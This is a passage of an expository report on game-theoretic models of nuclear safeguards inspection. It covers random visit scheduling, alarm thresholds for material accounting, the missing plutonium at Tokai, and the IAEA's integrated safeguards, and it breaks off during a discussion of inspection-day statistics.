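So far, the operator has had to fix its starting date at the beginning of the year. Suppose instead that it can see when the visit happens. It can then either start at once or wait until the inspector has left, when no one will come again before the inventory. If the visit takes place after *j* quarters, starting at once gives the operator *j* quarters before detection, and waiting gives it 4 − *j*. If it tosses a coin to decide, it gets two quarters on average, whatever date the inspector has chosen.

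The inspector can limit the operator to two quarters with any plan whose average visit date is the middle of the year. The threshold for *b*/*d* therefore rises from 11/6 quarters to 2, so the penalty must outweigh the gain from six months rather than five and a half.

Randomizing also stops being useful, because the inspector does just as well by visiting on an announced date in the middle of every year. The operator can still start a violation just after the visit, but the inventory half a year later exposes it and the operator is penalized. This holds only if advance notice does not help the operator hide the violation. If the operator can use the notice to put a dummy in place of the missing material, *β* rises and an unannounced inspection regains its advantage.

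The benefit of secrecy also depends on how much freedom the inspector has in choosing dates. With two visits and only three possible dates, the expected time to detection is 4/3 quarters whether or not the operator can see the visits, as long as the visits never miss a violation. Secrecy helps more when each visit has more possible dates.

### The cone of deterrence

When *b*/*d* is above 11/6, any plan deters if it keeps the expected time to detection at or below *b*/*d* for every possible starting date. The plan with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 is one of these plans. Kilgour named this range of plans the "cone of deterrence" in 1992.

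For an operator who cannot see the visits, there is one condition for each starting date:

2*q*₁ + *q*₂ ≥ 3 − *b*/*d*

*q*₁ − *q*₂ ≤ *b*/*d* − 2

*q*₁ + *q*₂ ≤ *b*/*d* − 1.

If *b*/*d* is 2 quarters, the plans that meet these conditions form a triangle. Its corners are a visit that is certain to happen in the middle of the year, equal probability for all three dates, and probability 1/2 for each of the first two. An inspector can choose among these plans to avoid holidays or to combine trips to several facilities. As *b*/*d* falls towards 11/6, the triangle shrinks until the only plan left gives the three dates probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6.

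The inspector can therefore use that plan without knowing *b* and *d*. Since it makes the operator's best expected time as short as possible, it deters a violation if any plan can. Avenhaus and Krieger consider this very helpful in practice, because the inspector often has only a rough idea of the payoffs. But the inspector can't tell from the plan whether one visit is enough. If *b*/*d* is 1.5 quarters, the plan is still the best available, but the operator violates anyway.

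How well the plan works also depends on whether the operator can see the visits. An operator who waits for the visit gets an average of 4 − 11/6 = 13/6 quarters, or six and a half months, because the plan sends the inspector slightly too early. If *b*/*d* is 2.1, the plan deters an operator who cannot see the visits but not one who can. An inspector who does not know whether the operator can see the visits should choose the middle of the year or equal probabilities, since either limits both kinds of operator to six months.

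### Diamond's model: a visit at any time

The next model, which Diamond published in 1982, comes from reliability engineering. It describes a machine that may fail unnoticed, causing losses that grow until someone inspects it. Diamond assumed that the failure happens at the worst possible time, as if an opponent had chosen it, which turns the problem into an inspection game. Visits and violations can happen at any moment in the year, and the operator cannot see the visits.

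Let the year have length 1 and let *q*(*t*) be the probability density of a single visit at time *t*. An operator who delays its start by a short time d*t* normally loses d*t*. But with probability *q*(*t*)d*t* the visit falls within that short delay, and the violation then lasts until the inventory instead of ending almost at once, a gain of 1 − *t*. The gain and the loss balance when

*q*(*t*) = 1/(1 − *t*).

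This density grows over the year, and the total probability reaches 1 at *t* = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the year starts in January, the inspector therefore never comes after the middle of August. The operator starts immediately with probability 1/e and otherwise before then. The expected time to detection is 1/e of a year, or 4.4 months, compared with 4.7 months for eleven month-end dates and 5.5 months for three quarterly dates, so the inspector gains from having more dates to choose from.

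To carry out the plan, the inspector draws a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and visits at time 1 − e^(−*U*). If *U* is 0.5, for example, the visit falls around May 24.

Diamond also solved the much harder game with any number of visits. In the solution, each visit falls in its own window of the year, and one random number, *U*, determines all the dates. With two visits, the first falls in the first five months and the second between then and mid-October. If *U* is 0.5, the visits are around March 20 and August 24.

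This plan fails badly if the operator can see the visits. Since one number sets both dates, an operator who sees the inspector on March 20 can work out that the next visit will be on August 24, and can violate the treaty for five months before then. Against such an operator, the inspector's best plan is to space the visits equally, which limits the expected time to detection to 1/(*k* + 1) of the year. The following table compares the two cases.

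| Interim inspections per year | Operator cannot see visits | Operator can see visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 2.6 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 1.8 months | 3 months |

For larger numbers of visits, Diamond's result is very close to 1/(2*k* + 2/3) of the year. Hiding the visits then helps about as much as doubling their number. Nuclear inspectors can rarely get this benefit in full, because the operator has to let them in and so sees each visit. They can get closer to it with remote surveillance, or if the violation takes so much preparation that the operator has to fix its date long in advance.

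In 1991, Canty and Avenhaus used a fable to explain to practitioners the value of random visits. An inspector has to visit a distant reactor three times a year between inventories, at fixed intervals of three months, so that no violation goes undetected for longer than that. To spend more time with his family, he proposes to visit on the last day of two randomly chosen months instead. With the best probabilities for choosing the months, the expected time to detection is 2.97 months, so he still meets the three-month goal with one fewer trip.

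The saving depends on the operator being unable to react to the visits. If the operator watches for the inspector, two visits give an expected detection time of four months, which misses the goal. The 2.97 months is also only an average. Avenhaus and Krieger calculate that when both sides play optimally, detection has about a 34 percent chance of taking longer than three months. With three fixed visits, it never takes longer than that.

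### When detection must meet a deadline

The average time to detection is of little use if the material is in a weapon after three months. The IAEA's model agreement of 1972 calls for both "timely detection" and deterrence "by the risk of early detection", and Avenhaus and Krieger connect these phrases with two types of model. In the models described so far, earlier detection is always better. In a critical-time model, the inspector wins by finding the violation before a deadline and loses otherwise, even if detection is only slightly late.

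For nuclear material, the deadline comes from the IAEA's conversion times. A conversion time is how long it would take to turn a given form of material into the metal parts of a nuclear explosive. It ranges from seven days for plutonium metal to one year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work.

In *Timely inspection and deterrence*, Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus added such deadlines to the analysis of deterrence. In their model, the inspector makes exactly *k* inspections in an agreed period, and the inspected party violates at most once. Inspections can miss violations and can raise false alarms that harm both sides. The paper covers both inspected parties who can use what they learn during the period and those who cannot, and derives conditions under which inspections deter violations.

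A simple version without false alarms shows how a deadline changes the best plan. The same facility has three quarterly dates for one visit, and the critical time is three months. The inventory detects any violation that starts in the last quarter in time, but only one of the three dates falls within the critical time of a violation that starts earlier. An operator who cannot see the visit will start when that date is least likely to be visited, so the inspector should give each date a probability of 1/3. If the inspector used 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, the operator would start in the third quarter and face a detection probability of only 1/6. The late date needs a higher probability than before because missing the deadline by a day is now as bad as missing it by months.

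The same reasoning works for other critical times. If *n* critical times fit into a year, the inventory covers the last one, and *k* secret visits are spread over the other *n* − 1. The detection probability is then *k*(1 − *β*)/(*n* − 1). To deter a violation, it must be at least *d*/(*b* + *d*), where *d* is now the whole gain from a violation not detected in time. The table gives the smallest number of visits that deters a violation if visits never miss.

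| Critical time | *b*/*d* = 9 | *b*/*d* = 4 | *b*/*d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 6 | 11 | 26 |
| 1 month | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 months | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 year | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The form of the material therefore matters at least as much as the penalty. A store of plutonium metal needs 11 visits a year at a penalty ratio of 4, while a store of low-enriched uranium needs none beyond the annual inventory.

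These numbers apply only if the operator cannot see the visits. An operator who sees the single visit at the end of the first or second quarter knows that nobody can find a new violation in time for at least the next three months. It can wait for this opportunity without risk, so no finite penalty deters it completely. Dresher's game, which Avenhaus and Krieger also classify as a critical-time game, has the same feature. By contrast, when the gain grows with time and the inventory always leads to the penalty, a visible mid-year visit deters the operator as soon as the penalty outweighs six months of gain.

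Whether a fixed number of visible visits can deter violations therefore depends on how other governments would treat a violator discovered too late. The model with a growing gain fits better if they would punish a theft as severely in December as in April. If they might hold back in December because the violator would by then have a nuclear weapon, the deadline model fits better.

### Effective and efficient inspection

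IAEA officials often describe their system as effective and efficient. Avenhaus and Krieger define an inspection system as effective if complying is the inspected party's equilibrium strategy, and as efficient if it achieves this at the lowest possible cost. By this definition a system is either effective or not, although they note that other writers treat effectiveness as a matter of degree.

With one visit and three possible dates, the system is effective if *b*/*d* is above the threshold for the given *β*. Since a lower *β* takes more work, an efficient inspector allows the largest *β* that still deters violations. For a store with 100 casks, that *β* determines how many seals to check.

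| Penalty, as months of gain | Largest *β* that deters | Seals to check |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.17 | 84 |
| 7.5 | 0.42 | 59 |
| 9 | 0.67 | 34 |

The efficient inspector leaves no margin for error. If it believes that the penalty outweighs seven and a half months of gain, it checks 59 seals, but if the true figure is seven months, the operator does better by violating and the system is not effective. Because estimates of *b* and *d* are so rough, an inspector that wants to be sure of deterrence has to inspect more than this definition of efficiency allows.

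Avenhaus and Krieger write that some inspection games give concrete advice, but that others treat an idealized problem and have no real application that they know of. A continuous-time model may schedule a visit for 2:17 on a Sunday morning, when the facility might not let anyone in, so Avenhaus and Krieger suggest moving the visit to the nearest practicable time. In their 2010 study, they count 36 possible combinations of assumptions about planning, timing, deadlines and errors, and analyze four of them in detail. They leave out inspectors who revise their plans during the year, because inspectorates would find such revisions hard to organize.

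Outside the nuclear field, theorists have written many papers about customs officers who try to catch smugglers crossing a strait, most of them variations on Dresher's game. Avenhaus and Krieger found no real application of these games in the open literature, though they suspect some exist and are confidential. They ask for patience, noting that calculus took more than a century to become indispensable to science and engineering.

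## False alarms in nuclear material accounting

The models of visit timing assume that the annual inventory finds every violation. This is plausible for a store of sealed casks, which inspectors can count, but less so for a plant that handles nuclear material in bulk, as liquid or powder. Inspectors there have to measure the material, and because no measurement is exact, they must decide how large a shortfall justifies an alarm.

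The accounts of such a plant resemble those of a warehouse. For each accounting period,

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The first three terms on the right give the book inventory, the amount the plant should hold. The last term is the measured inventory. If a plant starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 390 kg, its book inventory is 60 kg. If the measured inventory is 57 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for.

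*Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (US Congress, Office of Technology Assessment, 1995) gives three possible explanations for a shortfall in nuclear material: someone removed it, it is still in the plant but escaped measurement, or nothing is missing and the apparent shortfall comes from measurement error. Small imbalances are routine. *Japan’s Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, compiled by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, lists 1.0 kg of plutonium as unaccounted for in one year's balance.

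### Setting the alarm threshold

Suppose that the plant in the example measures its annual balance with a standard error of 4 kg, or 1 percent of the plutonium it receives, and that the errors follow a normal distribution. If nobody has taken anything, the material unaccounted for varies around zero. If someone has taken 8 kg, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb, it varies around 8 kg. The inspector raises an alarm if the figure exceeds a threshold *T*, in kilograms. The two error probabilities are then

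*α* = 1 − Φ(*T*/4)

*β* = Φ((*T* − 8)/4),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*.

| Alarm threshold | False alarm probability *α* | Non-detection probability *β* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 31% | 7% |
| 4 kg | 16% | 16% |
| 6 kg | 7% | 31% |
| 8 kg | 2.3% | 50% |
| 10 kg | 0.6% | 69% |
| 12 kg | 0.1% | 84% |

A threshold of 8 kg misses half of all 8 kg thefts. Only better measurement reduces false alarms and missed thefts at the same time. If the standard error were 2 kg, a threshold of 4 kg would reduce *α* and *β* to 2.3 percent each.

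A theft of a given size is harder to detect at a larger plant. At a plant eight times the size with the same percentage error, the standard error is 32 kg. Keeping the false-alarm probability *α* at 2.3 percent then requires a threshold of 64 kg, and the inspector misses a theft of 8 kg with probability 0.96. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1995 that conventional accounting probably could not reliably detect the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium a year at a plant processing much more than 100 tons of spent fuel. Japan was then building such a plant at Rokkasho.

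It considered more frequent accounting necessary at plants of that size, though perhaps still not sufficient. But more frequent tests create more chances for false alarms. Twelve monthly tests with an *α* of 5 percent each would produce at least one false alarm in 46 percent of years. To keep the yearly figure at 5 percent, the inspector has to lower the monthly *α* to about 0.4 percent. If the 4 kg standard error comes from twelve equal and independent monthly errors, a thief who takes 8 kg in one month will almost certainly trigger an alarm. A thief who spreads the same 8 kg over the year, taking two thirds of a kilogram every month, has only a 22 percent chance of triggering one. A single test of the annual total at the same yearly *α* would have a 64 percent chance of detecting either theft.

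In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) model an operator that can divide a theft between periods in this way. They suggest that if early detection has no extra value, the inspector need not raise an alarm before the last period, when it has the most information. If timing does matter, they show that under certain assumptions the inspector can judge a test by its average run length, the average number of periods before the first alarm, which should be long if the operator complies and short if it steals.

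### The cost of a false alarm

Avenhaus and Krieger add two payoffs for false alarms to their models. A false alarm lowers the inspected party's payoff by *f*, perhaps because the party has to interrupt production and defend itself, and lowers the inspector's by *g*, for the effort and damage to reputation. They assume that *f* is smaller than the penalty *b* for a detected violation, and that inspectors always eventually establish that the alarm was false.

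With these payoffs, one side's loss is not always the other's gain, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The basic timing models are zero-sum because the operator wants detection to take as long as possible and the inspector wants the opposite. But both sides lose from a false alarm, so they share an interest in avoiding one, as *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter of Avenhaus and Canty's book *Compliance Quantified*, points out.

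Take a single inventory that the inspector is certain to carry out. Compliance is now worth −*fα* to the inspected party instead of 0, while a violation is worth −*b*(1 − *β*) + *dβ*. Compliance pays at least as well when

1 − *β* ≥ (*d* + *fα*)/(*b* + *d*).

Without false alarms, the right-hand side is the usual deterrence threshold, *d*/(*b* + *d*). False alarms raise it because they make compliance less attractive, but the increase is usually small. If *b* equals *d*, *f* is half of *b* and *α* is 5 percent, the required detection probability rises from 0.50 to 0.51.

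The choice of *α* matters much more through its effect on *β*. The next table gives the lowest *α* that deters a theft of 8 kg at the plant with a standard error of 4 kg, where *f* is again half of *b*.

| Penalty ratio *b*/*d* | Lowest *α* that deters | Alarm threshold | *β* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2% | 11.4 kg | 80% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 7.9 kg | 49% |
| 1/9 | 26% | 2.6 kg | 9% |

An inspector cannot use a conventional *α*, as medical researchers do, because the choice of *α* affects whether the other side steals. An *α* of 5 percent causes more than twenty times as many false alarms as deterrence requires when the penalty ratio is 4, and does not deter theft when the ratio is 1/9.

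Avenhaus and Krieger write that inspectors nevertheless tend to set *α* at a conventional value such as 1 or 5 percent. They concede that nobody has yet applied their own method for choosing *α*, because it requires knowing both sides' payoffs. As the table shows, a wrong guess about the penalty ratio can make the chosen *α* wrong by a factor of a hundred.

### Announcing the threshold in advance

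One way to choose *α* is to treat it as the inspector's move in a game where both sides choose at the same time. In equilibrium, the inspected party then violates with positive probability. If the inspector were sure of compliance, it would know that every alarm was false, and would do best to set a threshold so high that no alarm ever occurred. The inspected party could then steal without risk. Avoiding false alarms gives the inspector a reason to stop looking for violations, just as saving the cost of visits does in the simplest inspection game.

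Suppose that *b* and *d* are both 1 and *f* is 0.5. The inspector loses 1 from an undetected theft, *a* = 0.5 from a detected one and *g* = 0.2 from a false alarm. From the middle row of the table, the inspected party is indifferent between complying and stealing when the threshold is 7.9 kg. The inspector must also have no reason to change that threshold. Lowering it very slightly increases the chance of detecting a theft by about 7.2 times as much as it increases *α*. If the inspected party steals with probability *q*, the benefit and the cost of doing so balance when

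7.2*q*(1 − *a*) = (1 − *q*)*g*.

This gives a *q* of 0.053, and an expected loss to the inspector of 0.044.

If the inspector announces the threshold of 7.9 kg and commits to it, the inspected party gains nothing by stealing and complies. The inspector then loses only *gα*, or 0.005, from occasional false alarms. A slightly lower threshold would make compliance strictly better for the inspected party and increase the inspector's loss only a little.

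Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir studied announcements of this kind in 1991. According to Avenhaus and Krieger's summary, when false alarms are possible, an inspector that commits to its strategy in advance can bring about compliance that it could not achieve if both sides chose simultaneously. If the only possible error is a missed violation and the inspector's payoff does not include the cost of visits, commitment makes almost no difference, because the inspector has no reason to be less vigilant when it expects compliance.

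Avenhaus and Okada extend the result to a series of tests. The inspector first finds the overall *α* at which the inspected party is indifferent, then chooses the test procedure with the lowest *β* against the best way of dividing up a theft. They write that various international safeguards systems already notify inspected parties of their procedures. Even after notifying the inspected party, an inspector that expects compliance still has an incentive to dismiss a shortfall of 9 kg as a measurement problem, so it must commit to what it will do after the measurement as well as to the threshold.

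Commitment also fails if no value of *α* deters violations. In Diamond's model, one secret visit that never misses a violation still leaves the operator an expected 4.4 months before detection. If the penalty outweighs only three months of gain, even the most sensitive threshold will not deter the operator. Avenhaus and Krieger also describe an intermediate case in which *α* can be too high as well as too low, because beyond some point a more sensitive test hardly improves detection but keeps adding to the burden on an honest operator.

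### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 percent of sites are in violation, a visit detects a violation with probability 0.9, and the false alarm probability *α* is 5 percent. Out of 10,000 visits, 100 are to sites in violation and produce 90 true alarms. The other 9,900 produce 495 false ones. So only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15 percent, are true, even though the test seems accurate.

False alarms would also take up the inspectorate's time. If it visits 100 compliant sites four times a year, an *α* of 5 percent gives it 20 false alarms a year. It could raise the alarm threshold, but it would then miss more violations. The next table applies the same normal distribution to the test in this example. Its last column gives the lowest penalty ratio at which a visit that is certain to happen deters a violation, ignoring the small effect of *f*.

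| *α* | Detection probability | Share of alarms that are true | False alarms a year at 100 compliant sites | Penalty ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 15% | 20 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 73% | 42% | 4 | 0.38 |
| 0.1% | 43% | 81% | 0.4 | 1.3 |

With an *α* of 0.1 percent, the inspector can usually believe an alarm but misses more than half of all violations. Inspections may still deter violations if the penalty is heavy.

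The share of true alarms is a poor measure of an inspectorate's performance because it also depends on how many sites are in violation. In the example with the 7.9 kg threshold, just over half of the alarms are true if the two sides choose simultaneously. If the inspector commits itself in advance, all the alarms are false because nobody steals. A government that cut the inspectorate's budget because all its alarms were false would remove the reason sites comply.

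### The missing plutonium at Tokai

The Tokai Reprocessing Plant, about 100 km north of Tokyo, began extracting plutonium from the spent fuel of power stations in 1977. In January 2003, the Japanese government announced that the total extracted was 206 kg short, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). This was about 3 percent of the 6.9 tons that the plant had extracted. The government denied that anyone had illicitly removed plutonium, and the IAEA agreed. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, still began its report by saying that enough plutonium for 25 nuclear bombs was unaccounted for. The term *f* partly represents news coverage of this kind.

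The 206 kg was a shipper/receiver difference, the gap between what one facility says it sent and what the next one measures on arrival. The power stations used computer codes to estimate how much plutonium their fuel contained. *The Effort for the nuclear material recovery from the reprocessing process* (Kato, Shimizu and colleagues, 2023) describes how Tokai chopped up and dissolved the fuel before measuring its plutonium in a tank. Any plutonium that decayed, stuck to the equipment or bypassed the tank therefore seemed to be missing.

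A working group of the Japanese government, the plant's operator and the IAEA traced 147 kg of the difference. The following breakdown comes from *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a report by Japan's science ministry (MEXT).

| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Washed off filters into the liquid waste, bypassing the measuring tank | 106 kg |
| Radioactive decay before measurement | 29 kg |
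| Stuck to discarded fuel cladding | 12 kg |
| Unexplained | 59 kg |

The operator and Los Alamos National Laboratory had developed a neutron detector to measure the plutonium on the cladding. The operator needed better chemical analysis to measure the plutonium in the liquid waste. The ministry considered the remaining 59 kg, about 0.9 percent of the plutonium processed, reasonable given the errors in the measurements and calculations. The IAEA confirmed the corrected figures. *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (The Japan Times, 2003) reports that the ministry attributed the discrepancy to a computational error. But just over half of the discrepancy in the ministry's breakdown was plutonium that had gone into the liquid waste.

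The investigation took years. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the IAEA and Japan agreed to randomly sample the liquid waste in 1996, seven years before the corrected accounts appeared. MEXT conceded that the correction had taken too long. Some of the material still unaccounted for after the correction was inside the plant. Kato and colleagues report that in 2022, while preparing the closed plant for dismantling, the operator dissolved and measured fuel powder left around the chopping machine, which further reduced the cumulative difference.

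The difference at Tokai grew by an average of 8 kg a year because several errors repeatedly made plutonium seem to be missing. Random errors, with a standard error of 1 percent of each year's plutonium, would have largely canceled out, leaving a typical total of about 14 kg after 25 years. The simple model of the alarm threshold assumes that an honest plant's figures vary around zero, so an honest plant with a constant error like Tokai's will set off alarms at a rate much higher than *α*.

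Tokai had already had another large discrepancy. In May 1994, Japanese officials admitted that 154 pounds (70 kg) of plutonium had built up as dust inside 17 glove boxes on a fuel production line, according to WISE (1994), the newsletter of an anti-nuclear group. A spokesman for the operator said it had never expected so much to get stuck there. The dust did explain the discrepancy, but a thief could offer a similar explanation, so inspectors have to measure the material before accepting one.

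### Checking before accusing

Inspectors can investigate each alarm and accuse a site only if a second check confirms the alarm. For this check, they might go through the records again, repeat the measurements, look for material stuck in the equipment or review camera footage. Suppose the second check also has an *α* of 5 percent and detects 90 percent of violations, and that its errors are independent of those of the first. The 20 false alarms a year would then lead to one false accusation on average. If 1 percent of sites are in violation, 77 percent of accusations would be true, compared with 15 percent of first alarms.

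The second check reduces the overall detection probability from 0.90 to 0.81, which raises the penalty ratio needed for deterrence from 0.11 to 0.23. If each investigation occupies a team for two weeks, the inspectorate also spends 40 team-weeks a year investigating compliant sites. But a confidential investigation should do less harm to both sides than a public accusation. With a lower *f* and *g* for each false alarm, the inspector can justify a more sensitive threshold at the first stage.

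The benefit depends on the second check being independent of the first. Measuring the tank at Tokai again would have given the same result, because most of the missing plutonium had never passed through it. The operator had to look in the waste and on the cladding. The IAEA also had evidence from seals, cameras and inspections, which did not depend on the accounts. MEXT cites these measures to explain why the IAEA saw no risk of diversion while the figures were still wrong. The Office of Technology Assessment considers such measures important but says their contribution is very hard to quantify.

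Investigations also delay detection. In the model with three quarterly dates, a two-week investigation raises the expected time to detection from five and a half months to about six. If the violator keeps gaining during the investigation, the penalty has to outweigh the gain from the longer period. The delay can also let a violator finish before being detected. The IAEA's conversion time for plutonium metal is only seven to ten days, so a two-week investigation would end too late even if the theft triggered an alarm at once. An inspector could ask the operator to stop work and seal the store during the investigation, but this would make each false alarm more expensive for an honest operator.

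Avenhaus and Krieger assume that the costs of a false alarm do not depend on when it happens, and that the game continues afterwards. These assumptions suit a discrepancy that inspectors can clear up in a few days, but not one like Tokai's, which lasted for years and made any new shortfall harder to interpret. The operator monitored the 2022 clean-out more closely. According to Kato and colleagues, it checked the calibration of the measuring tanks beforehand, added a sampling point where it expected uneven concentrations, and sent the Japanese regulator and the IAEA a provisional figure for unaccounted material every month.

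## IAEA integrated safeguards: fewer visits in exchange for more information

At the Tokai plant, seals, cameras and inspections gave the IAEA evidence that did not depend on the faulty accounts. Since 2001, the agency has applied the same idea to whole states under an arrangement it calls integrated safeguards. Once it has a good picture of everything nuclear in a country, it makes fewer routine visits to the declared facilities there and makes some of the remaining visits at random.

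### From a declaration to fewer visits

The process starts with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which a state declares all its nuclear material and the IAEA checks the declaration. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), rules called the Safeguards Criteria have specified since the late 1980s how often inspectors visit and how much they check for each type of facility and material.

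The frequency of visits follows from the IAEA's timeliness goals, which set how quickly it aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of material. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and unused highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for material such as low-enriched uranium, which would first need further enrichment or irradiation in a reactor.

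These checks mainly cover what the state has declared. The IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997, after the discovery of secret nuclear work in Iraq and North Korea. A state that accepts the protocol also declares its uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, all buildings on its nuclear sites, exports of certain equipment, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years.

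Once the protocol is in force, inspectors also gain the right of complementary access. *Strengthened Safeguards* (Goldschmidt 2001) lists three uses for it: looking for undeclared material at nuclear sites and mines, confirming that closed facilities really are closed, and resolving contradictions in the state's information. Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department at the time, stressed that this was not "access anywhere at any time". The protocol also requires multiple-entry visas that last at least a year, because inspectors can hardly arrive unannounced if they have to apply for a visa before each trip.

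A team at headquarters then evaluates the state as a whole, checking whether the state's information is internally consistent and matches the inspectors' findings and everything else the agency knows, including satellite images, publications and other governments' export records. Goldschmidt estimates that this takes roughly 15 months, and longer for a state with a large nuclear program. If the team finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared activities, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. Without the broader conclusion, the agency vouches only for the material the state declared.

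The broader conclusion makes a state eligible for integrated safeguards. Australia was the first state to come under them, provisionally, in January 2001. By 2014, 53 states were under integrated safeguards, and Japan Atomic Energy Agency figures show 71 in 2024.

In 2025, 182 states had comprehensive agreements and 138 of them also had an Additional Protocol, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad's summary of the IAEA's latest Safeguards Statement. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of these 138 states, the same number as in 2024. It was still evaluating whether the other 63 had undeclared material or activities.

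The IAEA has also become stricter about drawing conclusions where it can see very little. States with little or no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, and under the original version the agency carries out no safeguards inspections. According to JAEA's figures, the IAEA still drew conclusions for these states in 2023 but declined to for 15 of them in 2024. By the end of 2025, 11 were left. The IAEA explained that its board had offered a revised protocol in 2005, and that the agency could no longer draw a conclusion for states that still had the old one.

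### Spent fuel: from three months to a year

Under integrated safeguards, the IAEA can extend the timeliness goal for spent fuel at power reactors from three months to a year. The annual inventory then meets the goal, so inspectors no longer have to visit every quarter. Cooley and colleagues estimated in 2022 that this had saved several hundred days of inspection at light water reactors, the most common type.

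A state that stole spent fuel would need a reprocessing plant to dissolve it and separate the plutonium, and then another facility to turn the plutonium into metal. When the IAEA set the three-month goal, it assumed that any state might be able to do this. The broader conclusion is evidence that a particular state has no hidden plant for it. That justifies fewer visits, because the state would have to build a plant first, which gives the agency more time to notice that fuel is missing.

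In the timing models' terms, the broader conclusion lengthens the critical time from three months to a year, which removes the need for interim inspections.

The extension seems to weaken deterrence more if the violator gains something from every month without detection. Quarterly visits limit an undetected violation to three months, while the inventory alone allows twelve, so the penalty must outweigh four times the gain. But spent fuel is of little use to a bomb maker until it is reprocessed, so the deadline model probably fits this case better.

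The case for giving up quarterly visits then depends on how well the IAEA can find a hidden reprocessing plant. Suppose that 2 percent of the states under evaluation have one. If an evaluation has an 80 percent chance of detecting such a plant and finds nothing, the chance that the state has one falls to 0.4 percent. If the chance of detection is 30 percent, it falls only to 1.4 percent. The agency would report the same finding in both cases, but the first is a much stronger reason to give up the visits.

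### Random visits in place of routine ones

In addition to the annual inventory, the agency can make random interim inspections, in which it visits only some facilities between inventories and does not tell operators in advance which ones or when. In an example with 100 reactors, each used to have three interim visits a year and now receives at most one, at the end of a quarter.

For an operator who must fix the date of a violation in advance, a visit that never happens is equivalent to one that finds nothing. The earlier results for visits that miss violations therefore apply, with *β* equal to the chance that the reactor is not selected.

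| Interim inspections | Visits a year at 100 reactors | Expected time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Every quarter, on fixed dates | 300 | 3 months |
| One at every reactor, random date | 100 | 5.5 months |
| One at half the reactors | 50 | 8 months |
| One at a fifth of the reactors | 20 | 10.2 months |
| None | 0 | 12 months |

The first hundred visits cut the expected time to detection by six and a half months, and the next two hundred cut it by only two and a half. This is the best argument for replacing routine visits with random ones. But a one-in-five chance of selection still leaves the expected time close to a year, so it adds little deterrence unless the penalty is already almost heavy enough to deter a violation. Letting the operator watch for inspectors raises the time only from 5.5 months to 6 if every reactor gets a visit, and does not change it at the lower selection rates.

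Unannounced visits are more valuable when an operator can remove the evidence of a violation before a scheduled visit. Missing fuel is still missing a month later, but an operator who secretly irradiates uranium in a research reactor to make plutonium can take the uranium out before inspectors arrive on a known date. According to Goldschmidt, the IAEA developed and tested procedures for unannounced inspections at a research reactor while preparing to introduce integrated safeguards in one state.

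By 2014, the IAEA had schemes that allowed short-notice routine inspections at 46 facilities in 13 states and unannounced inspections at 50 facilities in 23 states. Goldschmidt saw unpredictability as a way to replace more complex and expensive measures, but added that it was difficult to get this benefit while disrupting the operator as little as possible.

Some of these schemes rely on "mailbox" declarations, in which the operator regularly sends the agency time-stamped electronic records of the plant's activity. The operator cannot take these records back, and inspectors who arrive at random can compare them with what they find. Without a mailbox, an operator with a few hours' notice could adjust the books to match the stock.

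This saves visits at a fuel factory, for example. If each drum of material stays on site for two weeks after the operator declares it, an inspector who wants to see every drum has to come 26 times a year. If the inspector instead decides at random every two weeks whether to come, and averages six visits a year, any false declaration has a 23 percent chance of a visit while the drum is still there. An operator who needs false declarations in four separate two-week periods faces a 65 percent chance of at least one such visit. Random visits therefore work best against thefts that require many small steps.

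A visit's thoroughness matters as much as its probability. Depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection, the Safeguards Criteria ask for a low, medium or high chance of finding a diversion, which the IAEA defines as 20, 50 or 90 percent. If a diverter has to take 5 out of 100 identical items, an inspector reaches these levels by checking a random sample of 5, 13 or 37 items.

These percentages correspond to 1 − *β*, so the detection probability is lower than they are if the inspector visits only some of the time. The next table shows the penalty ratio that deters a violation that the inspector has one chance to find in time.

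| Probability of a visit | Low (20%) | Medium (50%) | High (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 24 | 9 | 4.6 |

An inspector can reach a detection probability of 0.1, which deters at a penalty ratio of 9, by visiting half the time and checking 5 items per visit, or by visiting a fifth of the time and checking 13. The inspector checks about the same number of items on average, but the second plan takes fewer than half as many trips. An agency that visits less often should therefore check more items per visit. If it reduces both at once, the detection probability falls very quickly.

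### How much inspection time it saves

Xerri and Nackaerts estimated in 2004 that integrated safeguards would save around 5 percent of all inspection days, and around 20 percent at reactors and plants that make low-enriched fuel. The IAEA counts inspections in person-days, each a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours.

A linear regression on the agency's annual figures from 1980 to 2022 suggests a far larger effect. It relates yearly person-days to three changes in working methods: integrated safeguards, remote transfer of data from equipment at the sites, and voluntary contributions from governments. It also controls for the passage of time, the amount of nuclear material, and the number of facilities, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and Additional Protocols.

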